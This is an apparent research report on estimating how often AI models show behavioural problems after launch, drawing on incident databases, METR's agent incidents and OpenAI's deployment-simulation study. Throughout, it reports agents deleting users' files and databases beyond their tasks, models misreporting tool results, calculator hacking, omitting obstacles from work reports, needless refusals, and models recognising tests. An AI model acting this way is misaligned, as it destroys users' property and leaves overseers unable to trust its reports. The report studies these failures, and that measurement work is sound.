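Incident databases are meant to list each harmful event once, however many journalists wrote about it. Three of the main ones are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The MIT tracker only adds labels to the AI Incident Database's entries, so the three don't provide independent counts. All three count harmful events, whereas the numerator of the base rate counts launches, and one launch may lead to no recorded events or to dozens.

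### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit an article, court filing or other document, and human editors decide what to do with it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules and defines a "report" as a source document and an "incident" as the editors' own short summary of an event, with an ID number. An incident can have many reports attached.

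To record an incident, editors need a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. The system must also have helped cause the harm, meaning that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm generally counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a command to delete someone's files would usually not qualify if Codex's own sandbox blocked it.

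Submissions that describe a risk but no actual event go into a separate class called "issues". Lam and colleagues (2022) proposed this class two years after the database opened, when a backlog of such submissions awaited review.

The exclusions matter more for the base rate. Editors normally leave out degraded performance, routine downtime and errors that nobody relied on. A false or offensive answer counts only if it has a consequence, such as psychological injury, disclosure of private information or an unauthorized action. A habit such as ending answers with teaser phrases could therefore appear in a hundred million answers without producing an entry.

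Editors attach later articles and lawsuits about the same event to the existing incident. They can list a separate event under the first incident as a "variant" if it involves the same system, a similar cause and similar harm. But they may create a new incident if merging the two would hide something useful, such as a different victim or place.

The AI Incident Database lists the GPT-5.6 Sol deletions as two incidents, 1671 for Matt Shumer's files and 1672 for Bruno Lemos's database. This is reasonable because the mistakes were different. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, Lemos had asked for sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup, which emptied a table in the live database because the project's test settings pointed there. But both incidents followed one launch, so a base rate calculated by adding up entries would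 count that launch twice.

Atherton and McGregor also say that the database records public allegations and does not adjudicate every claim, so an entry does not confirm that an incident happened. Incident 1719, for example, concerns a Reddit user's account of Claude Code deleting about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds in September 2026. According to the entry, nobody has independently verified it. In incident 1676, from July, a developer who had given a Claude Opus 5 agent access to a live system reported that the agent had reset a live database with 22 tables. Both accounts may be true, but neither counts here without the confirmation required of other complaints in this report.

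### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software, while the AI Incident Database relies on editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor starts with Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then takes the events tagged with AI-related concepts.

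Language models do most of the rest. A small one, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the remainder into incidents, which caused actual harm, hazards, which plausibly could, and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. (All three are OpenAI models, so they also sort the news about OpenAI.)

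The software merges duplicates by finding the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and using o3-mini to check whether the new entry belongs with any of them. The monitor put the Shumer and Lemos cases into a single entry, which is closer to the kind of count needed for a base rate.

Incidents that stay in the news for months are harder to count. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. One entry, dated November 10, 2026, covers Australia's plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. If the monitor also has an entry from June, it counts the same breach twice. The AI Incident Database's rules would normally attach the plan to the original incident as a response.

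The machine-written labels can also mislead. The OECD monitor's entry on GPT-5.6, the year's best-known case of an agent damaging files, lists the system's task as "content generation", the same label it uses for deepfake shopping scams. Anyone who used that field to find agents that had damaged files would miss this case.

### The MIT tracker and its test

The MIT tracker uses a language model to label incidents reported in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. The tracker helps sort incidents, but it can't include any that the AI Incident Database lacks.

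The AI Incident Database normally excludes errors that stay inside testing, so almost all the incidents it includes are bound to have happened after deployment. The MIT AI Risk Initiative labels the overwhelming majority of incidents as post-deployment and no more than a few percent in any year as pre-deployment. Because of the exclusion, these percentages are not a base rate and don't show that testing missed nearly everything.

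The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested whether language models could label incidents as consistently as people. The researchers chose ten incidents, one from each of seven risk categories and a second from each of the three most common categories. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and labeled the incidents independently, using the same instructions as the models, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for each rating. The researchers compared this consensus with the labels from eight models, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time.

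There were five sets of labels: severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, risk category and a finer subcategory. For the first two, which run from low to high, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the sum of the squared differences between the two raters' scores, and D_chance is the sum expected if the same scores were paired at random. A disagreement between 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

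| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two people, severity of harm | κ = 0.31 ("fair") |
| Two people, EU AI Act risk level | κ = 0.56 ("moderate") |
| Eight models, EU AI Act risk level, original instructions | κ below 0 for four models |
| Opus 4.6, revised instructions | Equal to or above the human figure on all five sets of labels |
| Same label on repeated runs, average | 94% for Opus 4.6, 69% for Haiku 4.5 |

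The human reviewers' low agreement on severity matters most here. If agreement between two people reading the same documents is only 0.31, a count of "serious" incidents depends heavily on who rated them. Replacing the reviewers with a model whose ratings show about the same level of agreement doesn't solve this.

The result for Opus 4.6 is encouraging but weak. The researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where a model disagreed with the consensus, and suggest clearer instructions. They tested these on the same ten incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. The MIT researchers plan a larger study and will hold some incidents back for checking.

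The comparison with people also favors the model, because it compares the model's agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose two reviewers label ten incidents and disagree on four, and the consensus sides with each of them on two of those four. The reviewers agree with each other on six incidents, but each agrees with the consensus on eight. A model that matches the consensus on seven would beat the reviewers' six while doing worse than either reviewer.

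### Which of the known cases appear

The table below shows which of the cases described so far qualify under these rules. "Recorded" means the case has an entry. "Outside the rules" is an inference from Atherton and McGregor's criteria, not the result of a search.

| Case | Status | Entry or reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions, July 2026 | Recorded | Two incidents in the AI Incident Database (1671 and 1672), one entry in the OECD monitor |
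| GPT-4o's flattery, spring 2025 | Related harm recorded | Incident 1569, on one man's delusions |
| Grok's edited pictures, from December 2025 | Related case recorded | Incident 1511, on requests to restore redacted photos of women and children |
| o4-mini rollback, June 2025 | Outside the rules | No known victim or harm |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Outside the rules | Harmless |
| GPT-5.2's shortened thinking time, January 2026 | Outside the rules | Degraded performance |
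| Claude Code's three faults, spring 2026 | Probably outside the rules | Mostly degraded performance |

The o4-mini rollback would probably be missing from both databases even if their rules were looser. The OECD monitor needs news articles, and hardly anyone wrote about the rollback. The AI Incident Database could accept OpenAI's release note as a source, but the note mentions only a rise in content flags, not harm to anyone.

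*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covers incidents added to the database from May to July 2026, includes an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before a suicide attempt. The incident is dated March 28, 2025, four weeks before the update that OpenAI rolled back, so the entry can't be a record of that update's failure. It also entered the database more than a year after the event, so anyone searching for GPT-4o at the end of 2025 would not have found it.

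The Claude Code row is less certain because the editors haven't always kept regressions out. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October 2025 mentions "platform regressions" among the new entries, and the current rules date from October 2026. Atherton and McGregor also describe their exclusions as presumptions. If an engineer had documented a loss caused by Claude Code's missing reasoning, it might qualify, though the entry would cover that loss and not the model's general decline.

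The databases are therefore best at recording behavior that damages something belonging to an identifiable person. Of the ten corrections in OpenAI's model notes, only those for flattery and for responses to people in distress concern behavior that seems likely to leave evidence of such damage. Databases can't replace the developers' notes, but they can add serious cases that the notes omit, such as the file deletions.

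### METR's list of agent incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a much narrower list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores the cases for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five of the 44 had elements of both.

This is close to the kind of behavior that would count as serious here, but few of the cases could have surfaced through public use:

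| Where METR got the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |
| Total | 44 |

METR believes that most of the 24 cases from public documents happened during real use, but "real use" can include use by a developer's staff before launch. Twenty-one of the cases came from Anthropic's system cards, with 13 from the card for Mythos Preview, seven from the card for Opus 4.7 and one from the card for Opus 4.6. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so Anthropic probably found the behavior in these cases before the public could. The cases would matter for the loosest definition only if the behavior later turned out to be more common than Anthropic had suggested.

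That leaves at most five of the 44 as candidates for problems that surfaced after release. Two of those are anonymous, so outsiders can't link them to a particular release. None of the five can be counted without better evidence of which model was involved and whether the public was using it.

The list isn't a fair comparison of developers either. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases, but METR could include only cases that someone had described in enough detail, and Anthropic's system cards contained many such cases. METR also kept only the most interesting of its own findings, although its evaluations had produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. But METR says it can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

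### Why a rising total is not a rising rate

The AI Incident Database has more than doubled in size in a little over two years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) put it at over 750 incidents, based on more than 3,000 reports. By late November 2026, its ID numbers had reached at least 1846, which differs slightly from the total because editors sometimes retire duplicate IDs. Editors added 101 IDs from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026.

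The OECD monitor's total is about ten times as large. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from September 14, 2026, and about 18,935 when its newest was from November 10. The total grew by roughly 23 a day, although some of the increase could come from older events that the OECD was still processing.

Neither rise means that new models misbehave more often than old ones. Suppose five flagship models each have 100 million users in a year, and one user in 10 million has a problem that ends up in a database, for a total of 50 entries. Three years later, five new models have 300 million users each, and the rate has fallen to one user in 20 million. The total is now 75 entries, even though the risk to each user has halved. The share of launches followed by a problem is 100% in both years, because every model produced at least one entry.

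More reporting raises the incident count, just as more users do. If journalists go from covering one deletion in a hundred to covering one in ten, the count rises tenfold with no change in the models. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The trend therefore depends on the denominator, and total AI news is a poor one because a wave of product announcements would lower the share even if incidents stayed constant. A later OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, treats the monitor's data as a record of shifting media attention.

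Editors' choices also affect the total. At least 15 of the 148 IDs from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some reports of fake election videos there and worked backward through the local press. That is more than the 11 IDs in the whole category for chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

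The events needn't be recent, either. Only about a third of the first 122 IDs in that batch have dates within the three months, and one goes back to January 2020. The July deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol are missing from the batch because the editors processed them after its cutoff. The figures for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out.

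Most of the entries have little to do with a model misbehaving. In the same batch, scams, political influence operations and sexual deepfakes make up 64 of the 148 IDs, or 43%. In most of these, the AI probably did what its user wanted. Another 18 IDs involve robotaxis, robots and other physical systems. Only 22, or 15%, fall under chatbot harms or under agents and cybersecurity, and some of those are misuse too. The MIT tracker has a similar pattern. The share of incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and image, voice and video generators now account for around half of all reported incidents.

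The OECD monitor is broader still. Its entries for November 10, 2026 include a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts. The day before, it recorded that Claude had deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. The professor later recovered the files. All three entries add to the monitor's total, but only the deletion might count toward the rate of serious behavioral problems that appear only after release.

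Entries also often can't be matched to a particular launch. Of the first 122 titles in the May to July batch, only one includes a language model version, GPT-4o. Others use "ChatGPT", "Grok" or "Gemini", names that have covered many models. The full entries sometimes contain more detail, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but incident 1719's title and description mention only Claude Code, which can run several models. The date may not identify the model either, because people can keep using an older model after a new one comes out.

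Researchers could use an incident database to estimate a rate if they knew how much people used each model and what share of harmful events the database captured. Other industries have come closer to knowing that share. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, which take reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others who see the collisions. The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary submissions, and most of its top contributors come from civil society. The OECD monitor draws on news articles. Developers hold both the usage figures and users' private complaints to them.

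## What developers measure in live traffic and catch before release

OpenAI can estimate how often its models misbehave from a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, which nobody can do from an incident database. It summarized such measurements on June 16, 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and the paper by Williams and colleagues gives the details. The researchers mainly wanted to forecast a model's behavior before launch, but to check the forecasts they also had to measure its behavior after launch, which they did as rates with a known denominator.

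### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, starts with real conversations between people and an older model. Suppose someone asks GPT-5.2 for the train fare from Leeds to York, then asks what four tickets would cost. The researchers cut the conversation off after the second question, discard GPT-5.2's answer and have the unreleased GPT-5.4 answer instead. They repeat this for a large random sample of conversations. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades each new reply for known kinds of misbehavior, and an automated audit searches for new kinds. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior is the forecast. After launch, the researchers grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

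Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven mostly involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly involve dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made the forecasts for the three earlier models retrospectively.

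Real conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the samples from every conventional test, but only 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would therefore be more likely to show its usual behavior in replayed conversations.

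All 20 kinds of behavior appeared in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Their rates add up to about 1.4% of replies, but the share of replies affected could be lower because one reply can fall into several categories. A useful count of launches with behavioral problems has to require more than a single bad reply, such as a new kind of misbehavior or one that is much more common than before, because otherwise every launch would count.

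### The one new misalignment

The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these launches, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. For example, the model would use its browser tool to multiply a train fare by four, then act as if it had looked up the total. The total might well be correct, but the user would be misled about where it came from.

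A training bug caused calculator hacking by rewarding superficial use of web tools, according to a passage from OpenAI's research blog quoted by the forum user Jayjader. Calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior at launch. Like the goblins, it began with a misdirected reward, but it was much harder for users to notice. None of the ten corrections in OpenAI's model notes mentions it, so without measurements of live traffic it would probably be missing from this count.

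The researchers simulated the launch only after it had happened, although one line in OpenAI's summary suggests that the simulation found calculator hacking before release. The result is decent evidence that OpenAI could have caught the behavior, but this was an easy case for the method because the behavior was fairly common. The researchers call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

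Calculator hacking counts against GPT-5.1 even under the strictest definition, so the rate from this study alone would be one launch in four. Four launches are too few for a reliable rate, and they all came from one developer within eight months.

### How well the forecasts did

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
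|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The first row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. Across the three launches with forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

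The worst error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The behavior had tripled since GPT-5.2, although the forecast implied that OpenAI had almost eliminated it. Encouraging emotional dependence also rose sharply, although it was forecast to fall slightly. Such errors matter most to a developer deciding whether to launch, because they make a worsening problem seem to be improving.

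The researchers think most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. They tested this by having GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own traffic, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment rather than the users' messages. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They had generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they say they have since corrected this.

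The simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They were better in 11 of the 20 categories and worse in nine. They were slightly worse on average on the researchers' main measure, which scores how surprising the real counts would be under each forecast. Two or three common behaviors largely determined that average. Without the second row of the table, for example, the simulation would have scored better than that assumption.

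Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes predicting "no change" a strong baseline. The simulation beat that baseline in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair defense, but a developer doesn't know before launch which categories will change.

The simulation did better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three launches, both methods could make predictions for 13 large changes in harmful content. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, while the difficult prompts got seven right, about as many as guessing would.

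The dates of the forecasts also weaken the evidence. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the launch, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. They say that nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the revision. But the revised forecasts came too late to inform the decision to launch GPT-5.4.

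| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before launch | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April 20, after launch | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after correcting two data errors | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Here p is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better than its competitor. The simulation did not convincingly beat "no change" in any version, and it convincingly beat the difficult prompts only after the revision. Because the researchers made the final corrections after seeing the results, they don't treat the last figure as confirmation.

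### What an audit of 700,000 replies can miss

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a certain frequency. They audited about 700,000 of its real replies and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on that frequency, which they calculated in three steps.

First, they assumed that the audit would always notice a new behavior that occurred at least ten times in the sample. Second, they assumed that there were at most ten new behaviors to find. Third, they accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows a 0.5% chance for each. The threshold is the lowest rate θ that satisfies this condition:

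P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 replies) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

A behavior has to occur in about 0.00286% of replies, or one in 35,000, for a sample of 700,000 to be very likely to contain at least ten examples. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20. The expected number has to be well above ten because the actual number varies by chance. A sample will contain fewer than ten examples about 46% of the time if the expected number is ten, but only about once in 200 samples if it is 20.

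A rate of one reply in 35,000 can still amount to many replies because ChatGPT is very widely used. Williams and colleagues don't say how many replies GPT-5.4 wrote, so the volumes below are assumptions.

| Assumed replies a day | Occurrences a day at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 286 |
| 100 million | 2,860 |
| 1 billion | 28,600 |

At 100 million replies a day, a new behavior just below the threshold could occur about 40,000 times in the two weeks the sample covers, and the researchers could still report finding nothing. If one in 1,000 affected people posted a screenshot, there would be about 40 posts.

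The threshold is also the same for mild and severe behaviors. If a model destroyed something valuable in one reply out of 100,000, the sample would contain about seven examples on average, with a 17% chance of containing at least the ten that the audit is assumed to need. An audit might detect a dramatic behavior from fewer examples, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it. Separately, OpenAI doesn't expect the forecasting method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It recommends deliberate attacks and targeted tests for rare but severe failures.

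The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the audit notices everything that occurs ten times. Ten lies in 700,000 replies are easy to miss if each one looks plausible. The graders and the audit also rely partly on a model's written reasoning to show what it was doing, and the researchers warn that future models' reasoning may show less. The GPT-5.4 finding is therefore good evidence against a new misalignment that is common and recognizable, but much weaker evidence against a subtle one.

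### Why other records show more problems

In the same eight months, according to its release notes, OpenAI corrected how GPT-5 Instant responded to people in distress, how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking, and GPT-5.3 Instant's use of teaser phrases. These corrections don't contradict the study's finding of a single new misalignment, because the study left out much of what OpenAI's models do.

The analysis covered only the Thinking models, which excluded the faults in GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-5.2's reduced thinking time fell within the period, but a grader checking for 20 kinds of misbehavior would have no reason to flag a reply because the model had thought for less time. The habit of mentioning goblins also fell within the period, but a harmless habit of style isn't misalignment. The list of 20 has no category for flattery either. The closest categories are encouraging emotional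 dependence and reinforcing delusions, which flattery can lead to, but a model could flatter people constantly without doing either.

The researchers also excluded Codex, companies on ChatGPT Enterprise, and programmers who use the models through the API, which removes from the main analysis most of the settings where a model can delete files or change a database. They left out conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may choose those privacy options for their most sensitive conversations, so rates could differ there.

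The definition of "new" is also narrow. A behavior counts as new only if it fits none of the existing categories, however much more common it becomes. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies, and sexual content involving minors rose from 2.4 to 9.4. Neither counts as a new misalignment under the researchers' definition, but a journalist who discovered increases this large would call them a problem with the launch.

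OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts had indicated a rise in both categories, although they couldn't show how often unsafe answers would occur in ordinary use. On the prompts about minors, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.9% for GPT-5 to 8.7% for GPT-5.1. This report doesn't count such increases as separate problems, because nobody outside OpenAI could make the same measurement for Claude, Gemini or Grok.

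The traffic study found calculator hacking, which users and release notes did not report, but it did not find some of the problems they did report. There are therefore probably further problems that are absent from all three sources.

OpenAI has started to extend the method to coding agents, which are harder to simulate. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model make up the results of the commands. At first, when a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access to online services,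 the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of this kind for internal Codex use, though employees probably work differently from the public. OpenAI's simulation of staff use showed that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more than its predecessor, but users' files were still deleted after launch.

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations that volunteers had contributed to WildChat in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. In about 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than chance. The same conversations could be used to compare different developers' models, but the researchers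 checked the results only against ChatGPT traffic, so nobody yet knows how well WildChat predicts the behavior of Claude or Gemini.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest known example of a faulty model that never reached the public is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI canceled in September 2026 over dishonest reporting and unauthorized actions. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and Codex, and that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both faults. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

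Pearl, again citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had also become less lazy, but that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. This trade-off makes the failure easier to understand, because training a model not to give up can also teach it not to stop and ask.

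OpenAI had seen a similar regression in GPT-5.6 Sol less than three months earlier and launched that model with a warning. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter after the deletions. Outsiders can't tell which without comparable scores for the two models.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces the main findings of their system card. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over two faults, one of which was similar, though presumably more severe. If users find that GPT-6.2 leaves out obstacles, this will count as a problem discovered after release only under the loosest definition, and only if it is more common than OpenAI suggested.

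Mowshowitz also argues that similar scores may hide a decline, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them. The system card offers some support, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. This is a reason to put less weight on the scores, but it isn't proof that GPT-6.2 behaves worse in public.

### How withheld launches lower the rate

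The base rate counts only models that developers launched. Withholding a faulty model removes it from both the numerator and the denominator, which lowers the observed rate.

Suppose a developer trains ten models, five of which would show a serious problem after release. If it releases all ten, 50% of the released models show one. If it catches two of the faulty models and withholds them, the rate is three in eight, or 37.5%. If it instead repairs those two and releases them under new names, and they show no serious problem, the rate is three in ten, or 30%. In all three cases, half of the models were faulty after training.

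More generally, let p be the share of trained models that would go wrong and w the share of those that the developer withholds. If it never withholds a sound model, the observed rate is:

p(1 − w) / (1 − pw)

With p = 0.5 and w = 0.4, this gives the 37.5% above. The observed rate is the one to use when judging how far to trust a newly launched model, because the developer has already removed the faulty models it caught. The rate at which training produces faulty models is p, which is higher.

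One cancelled launch makes little difference to a failure rate based on several dozen launches. If 20 out of 40 launches had gone wrong, counting GPT-6.1 Astra as another failure would raise the rate from 50% to 51%. That would be a guess, since nobody knows whether the model would have caused a noticeable problem in public. But ten unknown cancellations of models that would have gone wrong would raise the rate to 60%.

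Developers have little reason to announce such cancellations. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because it already had a name and a planned release, and because Jain spoke to a newspaper. A developer can also find a fault, retrain the model for three weeks and launch it without disclosing the delay. Such repairs are probably much more common than cancellations, and they also lower the observed rate. OpenAI says it has already used deployment simulation to guide repairs and launch decisions, so a later count may show fewer problems partly because of this method.

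Delays for other reasons, such as concern about a model's capabilities, could also give staff extra weeks to notice how it behaves. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its safety testing of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outside testers have often had less time. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now get days with a model before release instead of the weeks they used to get.

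A model can cause harm before its public release. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents, then turned those incidents into new tests. The attack on Hugging Face also came from models in internal testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. The base rate excludes harm from unreleased models, which may be worse than most of the problems it includes.

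## How severe the problems were

The problems counted here range from mentions of goblins to sexualized pictures of children, so their number alone is a poor guide to how much they matter. Each problem therefore has a severity level from 0 to 3.

| Level | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A nuisance | GPT-5.3 Instant's teaser phrases |
| 1 | Worse reliability or candor, with no harm shown | GPT-4 Turbo's unfinished programs |
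| 2 | A breach of the developer's own rules that could plausibly harm users, or a confirmed loss of data | Bing Chat's threats |
| 3 | Documented grave or widespread harm to people, property or rights | Grok's sexualized edits of photographs |

A problem moves from level 0 to level 1 when people can no longer rely on the model as much as before. Using too many bullet points is level 0 because it is only irritating, but leaving out half of a program's code is level 1 because someone has to notice and finish it. Level 2 doesn't require actual harm unless the case rests on lost data, so it includes some of what Wei and Heim call "near misses", events that could have caused harm but didn't.

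Level 3 requires documented harm, so a grade partly depends on how easy the harm is to prove. A missing folder is obvious, but if a chatbot talked someone out of seeing a doctor, the harm could be far worse and never become public. Embarrassment to the company doesn't raise the level. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for six months, but nobody showed that the pictures had hurt anyone.

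MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has the closest published scale. It rates incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten categories are based on a taxonomy from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation.

MIT rates only harm, so the goblins and GPT-4 Turbo's laziness would probably both be Negligible in every category. The four-level scale separates those two cases but is much cruder at the top. It also forces a single grade on a case such as Grok's edits, which MIT could rate as grave for child exploitation and Negligible for property damage. (METR's scores for overreach and deception measure something else again.)

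Both scales require judgment. The earlier version of MIT's scale had ten categories and criteria that MIT described as quantifiable, but the two reviewers in MIT's test reached only "fair" agreement on severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes this partly to differences in experience and incomplete incident reports. The grades below rest on public records that are often just as incomplete, and no second rater has checked them. Many of the grades could reasonably be one level higher or lower.

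### The cases

In the table, "no sign" means no public evidence that the developer knew of the problem beforehand. "Noticed" means testers or staff had seen it, and "disclosed" means the developer had warned of it but underestimated it. An asterisk marks a product-layer fault. Corrections of the same fault share a row.

| Case | Level | Known before? | Reason for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostility, February 2023 | 2 | Unclear | It threatened one user and urged another to leave his wife |
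| GPT-4 Turbo's laziness, November 2023 | 1 | No sign | It left work unfinished |
| Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 | 1 | No sign | Wrong pictures and needless refusals |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 update | 2 | Noticed | It encouraged a user who claimed to have an eating disorder |
| GPT-4o's unused image tool, May 2025 | 1 | No sign | It didn't always make the pictures users wanted |
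| Grok's "white genocide" remarks, May 2025* | 2 | No sign | Inflammatory claims in unrelated conversations |
| o4-mini's content flags, June 2025 | 1 | No sign | Flags rose, but OpenAI described no harmful answers |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, July 2025* | 2 | No sign | Antisemitic posts in public |
| Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views, July 2025 | 1 | No sign | It consulted its owner's opinions when asked for its own |
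| Replit's deleted database, July 2025 | 2 | No sign | Confirmed loss of live data |
| GPT-5's reserved manner, August 2025 | 0 | No sign | Users wanted more warmth |
| GPT-5 Instant's responses to distress, until October 2025 | 2 | Unclear | Poor responses could harm people in crisis |
| Claude's misrouted requests, August 2025* | 1 | No sign | Worse answers |
| Claude's stray characters, August 2025* | 1 | No sign | Odd words and broken code |
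| Claude's dropped tokens, August 2025* | 1 | Unclear | Unpredictable errors; Anthropic had worked around a related bug |
| GPT-5-Codex's changes of language, October 2025* | 1 | No sign | Garbled output in a few sessions |
| GPT-5-Codex's deleting and rewriting of files, October 2025 | 1 | No sign | Risky, but with no loss shown |
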